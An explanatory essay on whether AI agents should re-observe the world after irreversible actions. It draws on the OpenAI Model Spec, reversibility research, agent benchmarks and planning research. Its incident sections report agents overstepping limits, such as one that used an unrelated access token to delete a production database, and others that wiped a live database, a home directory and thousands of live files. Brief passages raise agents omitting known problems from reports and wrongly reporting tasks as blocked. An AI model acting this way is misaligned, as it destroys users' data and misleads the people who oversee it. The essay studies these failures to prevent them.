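# Should AI agents re-observe the world after an irreversible step?

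## What it means to look again after an irreversible step

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may search a database, edit files, send messages or move money. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs each call and controls which results reach the model. Many tasks take dozens of calls, and some calls are irreversible steps, meaning that their effects are impossible or impractical to undo. Examples are sending a payment and deleting the only copy of a file. The agent's plan usually continues with actions that rely on the irreversible step having had its expected effect. The question is whether the agent should check the actual state of the world before taking those actions.

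The question arises from the way agents work. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, describe the usual loop as planning, acting, observing and planning again. They treat a run as a sequence of events. In an action event the agent does something to the world, and in an observation event the environment returns information. A reasoning event changes only the agent's context, the text that the model works from. (A fourth type of event covers users who change their minds midway, which is the paper's main subject.)

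On this account, an agent's situation has two layers. The epistemic state consists of the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, and the world state consists of the changes its actions have made outside. A harness can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting the context off at an earlier point, but it can roll back the world state only in part. Observations bring information about the world into the epistemic state. Between observations, the agent has only past readings and whatever the model has inferred from them. A bank balance that the agent read at 9:00 is still in the context at 9:40, even if the money has since left the account. A reading that was true when taken but may no longer be true is a stale observation. Both other people's actions and the agent's own make readings stale. After an irreversible step, almost everything the agent has on record about the affected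 part of the world predates the change.

### A payment, a cancellation and a note

For example, an agent might handle purchasing for a small manufacturer. The firm needs a batch of parts from supplier A, who ships when the money arrives. As insurance, the firm also has a standby order with supplier B. The agent plans to pay A by bank transfer, then cancel the standby order with B, and then note the payment in the accounts.

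The cancellation is safe only if the transfer reached A. If the bank rejected the transfer, or the money went to an account that A no longer uses, cancelling removes the firm's only other source of parts. B may sell the stock to another customer within the hour, so the cancellation could be nearly as hard to reverse as the payment.

The ledger entry is true only if the transfer went through. Anyone with access can correct a false entry, but it can still do harm before then because people act on ledgers. A bookkeeper who sees the invoice marked as paid will not chase it. If the agent opens the accounts a week later, it will find its own earlier assumption recorded as if it were a fact about the bank.

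### Three moments for a check

The agent could check before the transfer, just after it, or just before a follow-on action such as the cancellation, and each check serves a different purpose.

Before the transfer, the agent can check preconditions, the facts that must hold for an action to work or be safe. These include whether the invoice is still open, whether the account number matches the one A supplied, and whether the balance covers the amount. Only a check at this point can prevent a wrong payment, but it cannot show whether the payment worked because the payment hasn't been made yet.

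Just after the transfer, the agent can look for the postcondition, the fact that should hold once the action has worked. The usual method is a read-back, a query made after a write to see whether the write took effect. Here the agent would fetch the list of outgoing payments and find this one. If the money went astray, the read-back comes too late to stop it, but the standby order is still in place. A read-back can also come too early. A transfer that shows as "pending" has neither succeeded nor failed, so the agent gets a true reading that does not answer its question. (It is worse off still if the bank's system never replies to the original request, a case with its own remedies.)

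Just before the cancellation, the agent can check the current state of whatever the cancellation relies on. This check overlaps with the read-back but covers more. The bank may have returned the money overnight, or A may have written to say that the parts are out of stock. In the second case, cancelling with B would be a mistake even though the transfer worked. One look may serve both purposes if the cancellation follows the transfer within a second, but after a day the read-back is itself stale.

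An agent that made all of these checks around every call would get little else done, so whether a particular check is worth making depends on how likely a surprise is and how much it would change.

### What counts as looking

To re-observe is to read the world's state again. Several other activities resemble this, but an agent can do all of them without finding out whether A has the money.

An agent can rethink a step without looking at the world again. It can go over its plan, criticise it and write out every reason why the transfer should have gone through. Zhai and colleagues class these as reasoning events, which neither change the world state nor bring in information from it. Rethinking may expose a conflict between readings already in the context, such as a balance smaller than the invoice, and may lead the agent to make a query. But if the bank rejected the transfer at 9:41 and nothing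 in the context contains that information, the agent can't get it by reasoning.

Asking a human also differs from looking again, because a person can give permission or say what they want without checking what happened. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants to book a business trip to London. In the approved answer, the model lists the dates, hotel nights and $4,000 budget, and asks for confirmation before booking anything. The confirmation establishes what the user wants, but not whether the airline later issued the ticket. In the supplier case, if a manager approves the cancellation based on the agent's own report that A has the money, the approval adds no evidence that A has it. If the manager checks the bank account, that is a re-observation, made by a person and passed on to the agent.

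A fresh reading is hardest to distinguish from a tool's own "success" message, because the message is also an observation. Its value as evidence depends on the tool contract, meaning what the tool guarantees about its effects, its read-backs and repeated requests. Some services return "success" once they have accepted a request for processing, and others only when the effect is in place. If a bank guarantees that "completed" means the money is in the payee's account, a second query adds little. If "completed" means only that the instruction is well formed and waiting in a queue, the agent still has no evidence that the money has arrived. In both cases the message reflects the time of the call, and it can be out of date an hour later like any other reading.

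OpenAI tells its models to be wary of tool output, mainly to protect against commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Under its 2025 rules, instructions inside a tool's output carry no authority by default. That rule doesn't cover a false or premature "success", which contains no command. More relevant here, OpenAI separately asks the model to consider how trustworthy the tool and the counterparty are before it makes a call.

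### Degrees of irreversibility

Irreversibility comes in degrees, and three classifications from 2026 draw the lines in roughly the same places.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Reading a file or querying a database leaves the world unchanged. Creating a file is exactly reversible, since deleting it restores the earlier state. Sending an email is compensable, because nobody can unsend it but a correction may make the outcome acceptable. Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee is also compensable. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, as with a settled financial transaction or the deletion of unique data without a backup. The transfer in the supplier example may therefore not be irreversible until it settles, because a bank may still be able to stop a transfer it has not yet processed.

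They call actions with no effect "idempotent" and define the term formally by the condition that performing an action twice has the same result as performing it once, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a). Programmers use the word for that condition, which also covers some actions that do have an effect. For example, switching a setting to "on" twice has the same result as doing it once, but the first time changes the world.

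*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds a class called "hard to recover" between compensable and irreversible, for effects whose repair needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. It also sets stricter conditions for exact reversal. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party can have seen the change, received it or acted on it.

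They then labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The draft labels put 333 tools in the no-effect class, 115 in the irreversible class, and 88 in between. These proportions are rough. When Sufi rated a sample with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft label and 67 were more severe, so the draft may well understate how hard actions are to undo.

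*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible a proposed call is. The system searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the call and scores each step between 0 and 1. A step that restores the earlier state exactly scores w, the confidence that a human curator assigned to its entry. Some steps get this score only while a stated condition holds, and 0 otherwise. A step that only compensates for the call scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents something like a cancellation fee. An irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, a compensating step scores 0.72, so the system would refuse the call under the 0.80 threshold used in the experiments.

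| Degree | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | In the supplier example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect | Idempotent | R0 | Not scored | Reading the bank balance |
| Exactly reversible | Reversible | R1 | T1, T2 | The note in the accounts, until someone relies on it |
| Compensable | Compensable | R2 | T3 | The cancellation, if B will reinstate the order for a known fee |
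| Hard to recover | No separate class | R3 | No separate class | The cancellation, if only a manager at B can reinstate the order |
| Irreversible | Irreversible | R4 | T4, T5 | The transfer, once settled |

The results of Kang and colleagues count against forbidding agents to take irreversible steps as a general policy. They tested their gate with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The average task score rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain, with the largest gains for weaker models on airline tasks. On retail tasks, the score of one stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Task scores do not measure prevented harm, so the gate may have had benefits that the scores do not reflect. Still, much useful work consists of steps that are hard to undo, and an agent that does such work needs a way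 to deal with their consequences.

A refunded double charge shows how one step can seem to fit more than one class. Suppose the agent pays A twice by mistake, and A refunds the second payment a week later. The two entries cancel out on the bank statement, so the mistake looks compensable. During that week, though, the firm may have paid overdraft interest or missed its payroll, and the refund undoes neither. Waghmare and Sufi argue that a nominal refund does not by itself show that all the consequences are bounded. By their criteria, a charge is compensable only if a known further action leads to an acceptable state at a bounded, knowable cost. If the refund depends on someone at A agreeing to it, the charge is hard to recover. The right class depends on the firm's balance, the timing and A's willingness to return the money, none of which an agent can learn from the name of the payment tool.

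Even an exact undo can do damage if the agent doesn't first check what has changed. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file, then a later edit by someone else, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all eight trials, the restoration erased the later edit. A procedure that restored the copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit preserved the later edit and deferred the undo. So an agent may also need to look again just before it undoes a reversible step.

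The classes also matter for timing. Zhai and colleagues prove, almost directly from their definitions, that once an agent has taken a compensable step that conflicts with the user's revised wishes, even a better planner or model cannot avoid having to compensate for it. If the step was irreversible, the agent cannot satisfy the revised wishes in full. The same logic applies when a transfer fails unexpectedly. If the agent learns of the failure before it cancels the standby order with B, the firm still has that order. If it learns afterwards, the firm must reorder at whatever price B now charges, assuming B still has the parts.

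But classifying a step as irreversible doesn't show that it worked. Waghmare and Sufi define their classes for calls that succeed as requested and leave out tool malfunctions. An agent that knows a settled transfer is irreversible has a reason to care whether its own transfer settled, but it still has to find out.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that agents are expected to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The section "Control and communicate side effects" in the 2025 edition of the Model Spec tells the model to minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse. In one example, a user asks for a mailbox clean-up, and the approved answer proposes archiving old promotional emails instead of deleting them.

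When the model plans an irreversible action, OpenAI asks it to prepare for the plan failing or the system shutting down abruptly. The suggested precautions include backing up the state beforehand, completing a successful dry run, and documenting the actions taken and how to reverse them or limit the damage. In this guidance, OpenAI does not ask the model to look at the world again after the action.

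These precautions help unevenly with the supplier payment. A backup protects the ledger but cannot recover money that has left the account. A dry run could catch a mistyped account number. The record of executed actions comes closest to a check afterwards, but an agent can write "paid supplier A" because it made the call, without confirming that the payment went through. Checking the payment before writing that entry would fit the section's stated aim of avoiding "bad surprises". The 2025 text permits this check but does not call for it.

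The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it reorganised the guidance around five values, partly because its models "take more consequential actions in the world". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a changelog entry that makes "Control and communicate side effects" a user-level principle. In 2025 the section had root status, so neither users nor developers could override it. A user can now override it with an explicit instruction, so a purchasing manager could tell the agent to skip the precautions. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, but also reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. A related rule, still at root level, requires the model to treat the side effects of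 its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test.

The changelog entry shows the section's new rank, but not whether the advice on backups and dry runs keeps its 2025 wording or whether OpenAI has added a request to look afterwards. The precautions listed above are therefore safe to quote only as the 2025 text. The new edition does have a section on human oversight, in which OpenAI expects models to make errors and risks visible, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report by KIberblick. That would cover a failed transfer that the agent has noticed, but not one it missed because it never looked.

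All of this describes intended behaviour. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that only using the models can show how closely they follow it.

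## What incidents and benchmarks show about agents that do not check

Since mid-2025, several developers have published accounts of agents that destroyed their files or databases. In some cases, an early step went wrong and the agent caused the damage by continuing as if it had worked. Checking the result of that step could have prevented the loss. In most cases, the destructive step was itself the mistake, and the data was gone before anyone could check. Checking afterward could at best have limited the damage, and how much depends on details such as whether the deletion happened all at once.

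### Losses caused by later actions

In the clearest case, from July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a command to create a folder failed, and the assistant reportedly misinterpreted the failure and carried on as if the folder existed. It then ran commands to move files there, which overwrote all but one of the files. Attempts to reverse the moves failed.

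The pattern of loss fits how move commands commonly work. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes into it. If no such folder exists, the command renames the file to the destination name, and each later file moved there replaces the one before it.

Creating a folder is easy to reverse, and a failed attempt changes nothing. The irreversible steps here were the moves, and they were irreversible only because the folder was missing. An agent that looked again only after steps it considered irreversible would have skipped the most useful check, a directory listing right after the folder command. It could still have caught the problem by listing the directory after the first move. The listing would have shown one oddly named file and no folder, and nothing would have been lost yet, since the first move only renames a file.

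Another loss seems to have come from an attempted repair. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* that an agent running on an Anthropic model had mistaken the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an error. If that account is right, the clean-up did far more harm than the error would have. Listing the directory just before the wipe would have shown that it held much more than a temporary copy. Waghmare and Sufi's file-restoration trials went wrong in a similar way, because the undo relied on an outdated picture of what was there.

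### Destructive steps that were themselves the mistake

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Founder Jer Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix them by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single deletion request.

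The volume held the live database. Railway stored the backups on the same volume, so the same request deleted them too. The operation took nine seconds. The most recent backup Crane could recover at the time was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

The agent had not checked which environment the volume belonged to. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and added, "I didn't verify." A simple read-back after the request would not have made up for this missing precondition check, because it would have confirmed that the volume was gone, which was the intended result. Only a broader check that included the live database would have revealed the damage.

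Even that check would have achieved little in April, because the agent could not undo the deletion. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, quotes Railway's explanation that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but one sent through its programming interface took effect immediately. Both routes now allow 48 hours. An agent that repeated the mistake today could still rescue the database if it then looked at the live version, so the change has made checking afterwards much more useful.

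A database deletion in July 2026 also began when an agent treated live data as disposable. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma empties and rebuilds a scratch copy called a shadow database. The agent ran the comparison command and named the live database as the shadow.

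Prisma emptied the site's database and rebuilt it from an outdated set of instructions. The reset hit all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the outdated instructions did not include them. The command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a harmless comparison, and the command would have left the site's data alone if it had been given a real scratch database. An agent that judged the risk by the name would have seen no reason to check before or after running it.

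In this case the agent did check afterwards. Within minutes it wrote that it had to stop and look for damage, and then it told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The check could not restore the rows, but it interrupted work on a site whose data was gone and prompted the developer to start recovery from backups and copies held elsewhere.

A check partway through might have saved some of the files that a coding agent deleted in September 2026. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") retells the account of a developer who was working on software for analysing stock options. He or she had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy the necessary files, correct the copies and test them without touching the originals. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers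 to the live files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, it followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were due for deletion and 48,218 were live. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* (2026) reports that the deletion took 103 seconds and that the Reddit post behind the story is no longer online.

The losses average about 79 live files per pointer. An agent that cleared one of these folders and checked that the live files were still there before continuing would have lost about 79 files instead of 48,218. This works when an agent can divide a large job into many small deletions. It would not have helped PocketOS, where a single request removed everything.

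The damage also reached the project's Git repository, which stores past versions of files. Git's index, which lists the tracked files, survived, but the stored contents and the history needed to restore them did not. A query of the index could still have returned thousands of file names, and an agent that took them as proof of a working backup would have been wrong. A check therefore has to read whatever the next action needs.

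### Why these reports say little about cause

Much of the detail about the agents' reasoning comes from the agents themselves, which is why The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the PocketOS story. When a user asks a model why it did something, the model writes an explanation based on the text in its context, which may not match what produced the action. Someone with a log of tool calls can confirm that the agent never queried the volume's environment, but not that it "guessed".

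People also disagree about what to blame. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) covers the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. According to sources cited by the newspaper Aftonbladet, an agent with access to the production server deleted the edit. The backup system had failed, and the makers had to cut the season again from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be true, since a person decides what an agent can access. Crane, too, spends more of his post on Railway's tokens, backups and lack of a confirmation step than on the agent's failure to check. Any of several changes might have prevented the loss, and we can't tell from the incident alone which matters most.

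Published incidents leave out many relevant cases, because developers rarely write about an agent that skipped a check without causing harm, or about one whose check prevented a loss. Without those cases, we cannot calculate how much skipping a check raises the risk. Experiments can come closer, because researchers record successful runs as well as failures.

### Errors in state-changing steps

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether all of an agent's actions contribute equally to failure. It studies runs by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model Qwen3-Thinking on τ-Bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. It separates mutating actions, which change the environment (for example, by cancelling a booking or issuing a refund), from non-mutating actions, which only gather information. Mutating actions are a broader category than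 irreversible ones, since they include changes that are easy to undo.

They then compared each run with a successful reference run for the same task. The mutating distance is the absolute difference between the number of mutating actions in the two runs. For example, if a run has three refunds and the reference has two, the mutating distance is 1. They calculated the non-mutating distance in the same way, then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change with each unit of one distance while the other is held fixed.

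Each additional mutating deviation was associated with 87 to 96% lower odds of success on airline tasks and 55 to 92% lower odds on retail tasks, depending on the model. (The abstract swaps the two upper figures.) Each additional non-mutating deviation was associated with only 1 to 19% lower odds. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of success, or odds of 3 to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, one mutating deviation multiplies those odds by 0.04, which lowers the chance of success to about 11%. One non-mutating deviation multiplies them by 0.81, which lowers the chance to about 71%.

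The scoring partly explains the size of this contrast. τ-Bench grades a run largely by comparing the final database with the correct one. Unlike an extra query, an extra refund changes the database, so it will usually fail the run whatever led the agent to make it. The distance also counts actions without regard to their content, so an agent that makes the right number of refunds but refunds the wrong order has a mutating distance of zero. The results do not imply that reading is unimportant, because a run can contain as many queries as the reference and still lack the one that would have prevented the error.

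The regression supports concentrating care on mutating actions, which made up only 14 to 18% of the steps, but it does not show that the failed runs lacked a check.

Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard on that basis, also called SABER. Before each mutating action, a helper model describes the proposed call in plain language, with its main preconditions and intended effects, and asks the user to confirm it. The helper also inserts a short reminder of the rules that apply. To keep the context from filling with old confirmations, it summarises earlier parts of the conversation and brings back only the relevant ones.

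On a version of τ-Bench that the researchers had corrected for faulty tasks, the safeguard raised Qwen3-Thinking's score from 58.5% to 78.2% on airline tasks and from 66.9% to 77.7% on retail tasks. The stronger models gained less. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 72.1% to 80.3% on airline tasks but fell from 82.3% to 81.0% on retail tasks. When the researchers tested the safeguard's parts separately with Qwen3-Thinking, reminders and confirmations each added about ten percentage points on airline tasks, and the two together added about twenty. On retail tasks, each part alone scored higher than the two combined.

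Neither the reminders nor the confirmations, which in these tests came from another language model playing the customer, gave the agent a new reading of the airline's system after it acted. The gains are therefore evidence for extra care before state-changing steps, but they don't show how much checking afterwards would add.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

An agent can reach the right result without having good reason to act. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. It may pick the right charge and amount without checking that the charge is a duplicate. A benchmark that grades only the final state would count this as a success, but the paper's benchmark, SafeActBench, counts it as a failure.

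SafeActBench has 656 simulated cases from six areas, including customer service, healthcare and legal and financial work. Each case has a hidden list of the facts that the agent must establish before each action. An action is supported when the agent has established every fact on that action's list before taking it. An "Evidence Ledger" records where each fact came from and which person, charge or device it describes. If the agent reads that charge C1 was $49.99, it has not established the amount of charge C2, even if C2 is also $49.99.

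The ledger also covers the results of earlier actions. If a refund returns the number R42, a later message to the customer must use that number, not one from another refund. If a tool's reply does not show whether the state changed, the agent must observe the current state before continuing. A program checks all this from the record of tool calls, without a language model as judge. Reviewers examined 300 of its verdicts on individual actions and disagreed with five.

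The researchers tested five models, each in its usual harness, such as Claude Code for Claude Opus 5 or Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a simple harness built with the Inspect framework and shared by all five. Scores in the usual harnesses, in per cent, were as follows.

| What the agent must do | Cases | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
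| Judge a proposed action from given facts | 86 | 97.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Investigate, then correctly do nothing | 175 | 63.4 | 65.7 | 49.1 | 72.6 | 34.3 |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 60.3 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 58.8 | 32.1 |
| Carry out a chain of actions | 132 | 60.6 | 58.3 | 65.2 | 59.8 | 12.1 |
| Carry out actions with branching dependencies | 132 | 65.9 | 64.4 | 59.1 | 53.8 | 34.1 |

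Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best overall score, at 67.2%. It judged 97.7% of the proposed actions correctly but succeeded in only 60 to 66% of cases where it had to investigate or act for itself. GLM-5.2 judged actions just as well but did far worse in practice, so an agent's skill at judging proposed actions is a poor predictor of how it will behave.

The judging cases differed from the others and might have been easier, so Lin and colleagues turned 100 of the single-action cases into judging cases by supplying the evidence and a valid action. DeepSeek in the shared harness judged 95% of these cases correctly and carried out 52%. GLM in its usual harness judged 99% correctly and carried out 33%. Differences in case difficulty therefore don't fully explain the gap between judging and acting.

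The gap is much smaller when the agent only has to find the evidence. In another test with 99 scenarios, the agent always received a proposed action, but either received the facts too or had to look them up. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 100% with the facts supplied and 94.9% without them, and GPT-5.6 in Codex scored 99.0% and 93.9%. These models seem to be able to find what they need when they have a specific action to assess, and to do worse when they must also work out which action to take. Part of the improvement may come from the grading, though, because this test graded only the final decision, not whether the agent had established every required fact.

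### Acting too early and stopping too early

Lin and colleagues also found that, in the single-action cases, agents made their first attempt before gathering all the evidence in 37.0 to 66.9% of the runs in which they tried to act. When they gathered all the evidence first, they succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten pairs.

The runs with complete evidence succeeded over 93% of the time, but they may also have been the easier ones, so making agents gather the evidence might not raise success that high. Lin and colleagues tested an add-on, SCGR-Select, which has the agent write down its open questions, choose queries to answer them and cite the answers when it submits an action. Single-action success rose from 60.3 to 66.4% for Claude Opus 5, from 52.7 to 74.0% for GPT-5.6 and from 58.8 to 78.6% for Qwen3.8, but fell from 32.1 to 27.5% for GLM-5.2. None of these four models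 came close to 93% with the add-on.

Stopping agents from acting too early can make them fail to act when they should. GLM-5.2 acted before it had the evidence in 66% of single-action cases in its usual harness and 29% in the shared one. But the share of cases in which it wrongly took no action rose from 1% to 37%, so its overall failure rate hardly changed.

In cases where the correct outcome was to do nothing, agents stopped before finishing their investigation in 21.7 to 62.9% of runs. These agents did no harm, and Lin and colleagues warn against treating a low score on these cases as a rate of unsafe actions. In one case, Claude Opus 5 made every required query and attempted no refund, but failed because it reported the request as blocked when the correct answer was to defer it.

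### Chains of actions

The chained cases are closest to the supplier example, where the agent pays A and then cancels with B, and two of the measurements apply to them. The first is the share of runs in which a required fact was missing when the agent reached an action. In straight chains, this ranged from 12.1% for DeepSeek in the shared harness to 80.3% for GLM in its usual one, with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code at 36.4%. The second is the share of runs in which the agent carried out at least one action but the whole workflow failed. This ranged from 12.1% to 33.3%, with Claude Code at 27.3%. The two problems often occurred in the same run.

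A partly completed workflow can be worse than one that never began. In one published example, Claude Opus 5 submitted a compliance report, archived the receipt and created a task for the deadline, but the simulator blocked the last required step, closing the filing, because the agent had not read the required legal rule. By then the regulator already had the report. In another, GPT-5.6 switched on diagnostic logging in a live system and then tried to create a task to validate the change. The simulator rejected the task because the agent had entered the wrong identifier, so the change stayed in place with nobody assigned to validate it.

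In both examples the agent had correctly carried forward what the earlier actions returned. Claude was missing a rule it could have read at the start, and GPT-5.6 had confused two identifiers, so checking whether the previous action had worked would not have helped either of them. Lin and colleagues chose these runs because they were clear, not because they were typical, but the overall figures are also ambiguous, because a "missing fact" may be the result of the previous action or an unrelated rule, amount or permission. For many steps the benchmark also accepts a tool's reply as sufficient evidence, and requires a separate observation only where the reply does not establish the new state. The 36.4% for Claude Code is therefore not the rate at which it failed to look again after its own actions.

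Tests of the SCGR-Select add-on give indirect evidence about the value of seeing results along the way. An agent using it finishes its research first, then submits the whole workflow at once, with placeholders for results that do not exist yet, so it cannot look at anything between actions. On the branching cases, Claude Opus 5 fell from 65.9% to 39.4% and GPT-5.6 from 64.4% to 32.6%, although both had improved on single actions. These drops would be expected if the two models relied on intermediate results to correct their course. But Qwen3.8 rose from 53.8% to 65.2% under the same restriction, and about 11% of GPT-5.6's runs with the add-on did not finish. The add-on changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of looking between actions.

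### When agents look and act anyway

A check helps only if the agent changes course when the result warrants it. Lin and colleagues took 43 of the single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable, so that the agent could no longer establish that the action was justified. They tested DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, each in its usual harness. The agents acted less often than before, but they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had queried the tool that should have held the missing record, though this does not prove that it noticed the gap before it acted.

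A record that contradicted the action had a stronger effect, lowering the probability of acting by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points in the 22 cases where this was possible. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no reliable difference.

The most surprising result was that agents acted less often when the person requesting the action said somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, even though the record was still unavailable. DeepSeek acted in 6 of 43 cases instead of 23, GLM in 10 instead of 20, and Qwen in 6 instead of 23. Perhaps a claim that conflicts with the record draws attention to the gap, while an empty result is easy to overlook. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment measured only what the agents did.

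When an agent checks a payment it has just made and finds no record of the transfer, that is also an empty result. These experiments removed evidence needed before a single action, and Lin and colleagues have not yet tested this partway through a chain of actions. If agents treat empty results the same way there, some would query the bank, find no transfer and still cancel the standby order.

### When someone else takes the next action

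One agent may take the irreversible step and another the follow-on action. A company might have one agent make payments and another manage suppliers, and each could assume that the other has checked the transfer. People do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Teams of agents may behave in the same way, but τ-Bench and SafeActBench both test one agent at a time, so their results cannot show whether teams do.

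An agent could also discover a problem and leave it out of its report, though the agents in the July and September deletions told the developer what they had broken.

Looking again would not fix this kind of omission, because the agent already has the information. The harm comes when a manager or another agent reads the report, assumes the work is done and acts on that assumption.

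## What to check: execution monitoring in planning research

After an irreversible step, an agent could check hundreds of things, from bank balances to every file in a project, but only a few matter. Planning researchers have worked on how to pick these out since the early 1970s. They call the problem execution monitoring, which means checking, while a plan runs, that the conditions it relies on still hold. Their main answer is to work out from the plan which facts the remaining steps depend on.

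### PLANEX and the triangle table

One of the first such systems controlled Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. A program called STRIPS made the plans, and another called PLANEX carried them out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains that the robot could not simply run through the steps because an action might not do what the planner intended, sensor data might be wrong, and mechanical tolerances could introduce errors. Making a new plan after every step would avoid many of these problems, but *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) rejected that as too inefficient.

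STRIPS describes an action by its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. To push a box through a door, for example, the robot must be in the same room as the box, and the door must lead to the next room. The action adds the fact that both are in the next room and deletes the fact that they are in the first.

PLANEX stores the plan as a triangle table, which shows which facts each step needs and where they come from. The table below does this for the supplier example, in which the agent pays A, cancels the standby order with B and enters the payment in the accounts. The preconditions are ones somebody might plausibly write down. The only precondition for the cancellation is an open order, because that is all B's website requires.

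| | True at the start | Added by the payment | Added by the cancellation | Added by the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying A needs | Invoice open; account number correct; balance sufficient | | | |
| Cancelling with B needs | Standby order open | Nothing | | |
| Entering the payment needs | Accounts open for entries | A has the money | Nothing | |
| The goal needs | A has the parts | A has the money | Standby order cancelled | Payment in the accounts |

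The facts that must hold before a step are those in its row and every row below it, but only in the columns for the start and for earlier steps. Fikes and his co-authors call this block a kernel. The kernel for the cancellation contains four facts: the standby order is open, the accounts are open for entries, A has the parts, and A has the money.

After each action, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal. If every fact in the goal's row holds, it stops. Otherwise it carries out the latest step whose kernel holds. If no kernel holds, STRIPS makes a new plan. The robot can therefore skip steps that have become unnecessary and repeat steps that failed. In an example from Fikes, the robot has to push three boxes together. It discovers that two of them are already touching, so it skips the step of pushing those two together. It then finds a door closed, and STRIPS plans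 a route through another room.

Repeating a failed step is usually harmless for a robot pushing a box. In the lecture slides *Planning and Acting*, an agent similarly paints a chair, sees that it is still not red and applies another coat. But the same rule would pay A twice if the first transfer is slow to appear, the invoice still shows as open and the balance covers a second payment. Fritz (2005) also points out in the survey *Execution Monitoring* that PLANEX can repeat an action forever if the action's description lists an effect that the action never has. An agent that handles payments can use PLANEX's method of choosing what to check, but it needs a different rule for what to do when a check fails.

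### Monitoring actions, plans and goals

In action monitoring, the agent checks only the preconditions of the next action. Lascarides notes in a university lecture, *Planning and acting in the real world*, that an agent limited to action monitoring carries on until something fails. In plan monitoring, the agent checks everything the rest of the plan needs, as PLANEX does. In goal monitoring, it checks whether the goal is still the right one.

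Suppose the agent pays A in the afternoon, the bank returns the money overnight, and the agent turns to the cancellation in the morning. With action monitoring, the agent checks that the standby order is open and cancels it. It looks for the money only when it goes to enter the payment, so it discovers that A doesn't have it after the standby order is gone. With plan monitoring, the agent reads all four facts in the kernel before cancelling, finds that A has not been paid, and stops while the firm still has an order with B.

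Action monitoring would also catch the fault if someone added "A has the money" to the preconditions of the cancellation, but they would have to foresee the problem. Cancelling an order with one company does not generally depend on having paid another, so the condition belongs to this plan and not to the cancellation tool. Plan monitoring checks the condition because a later step and the goal both need it.

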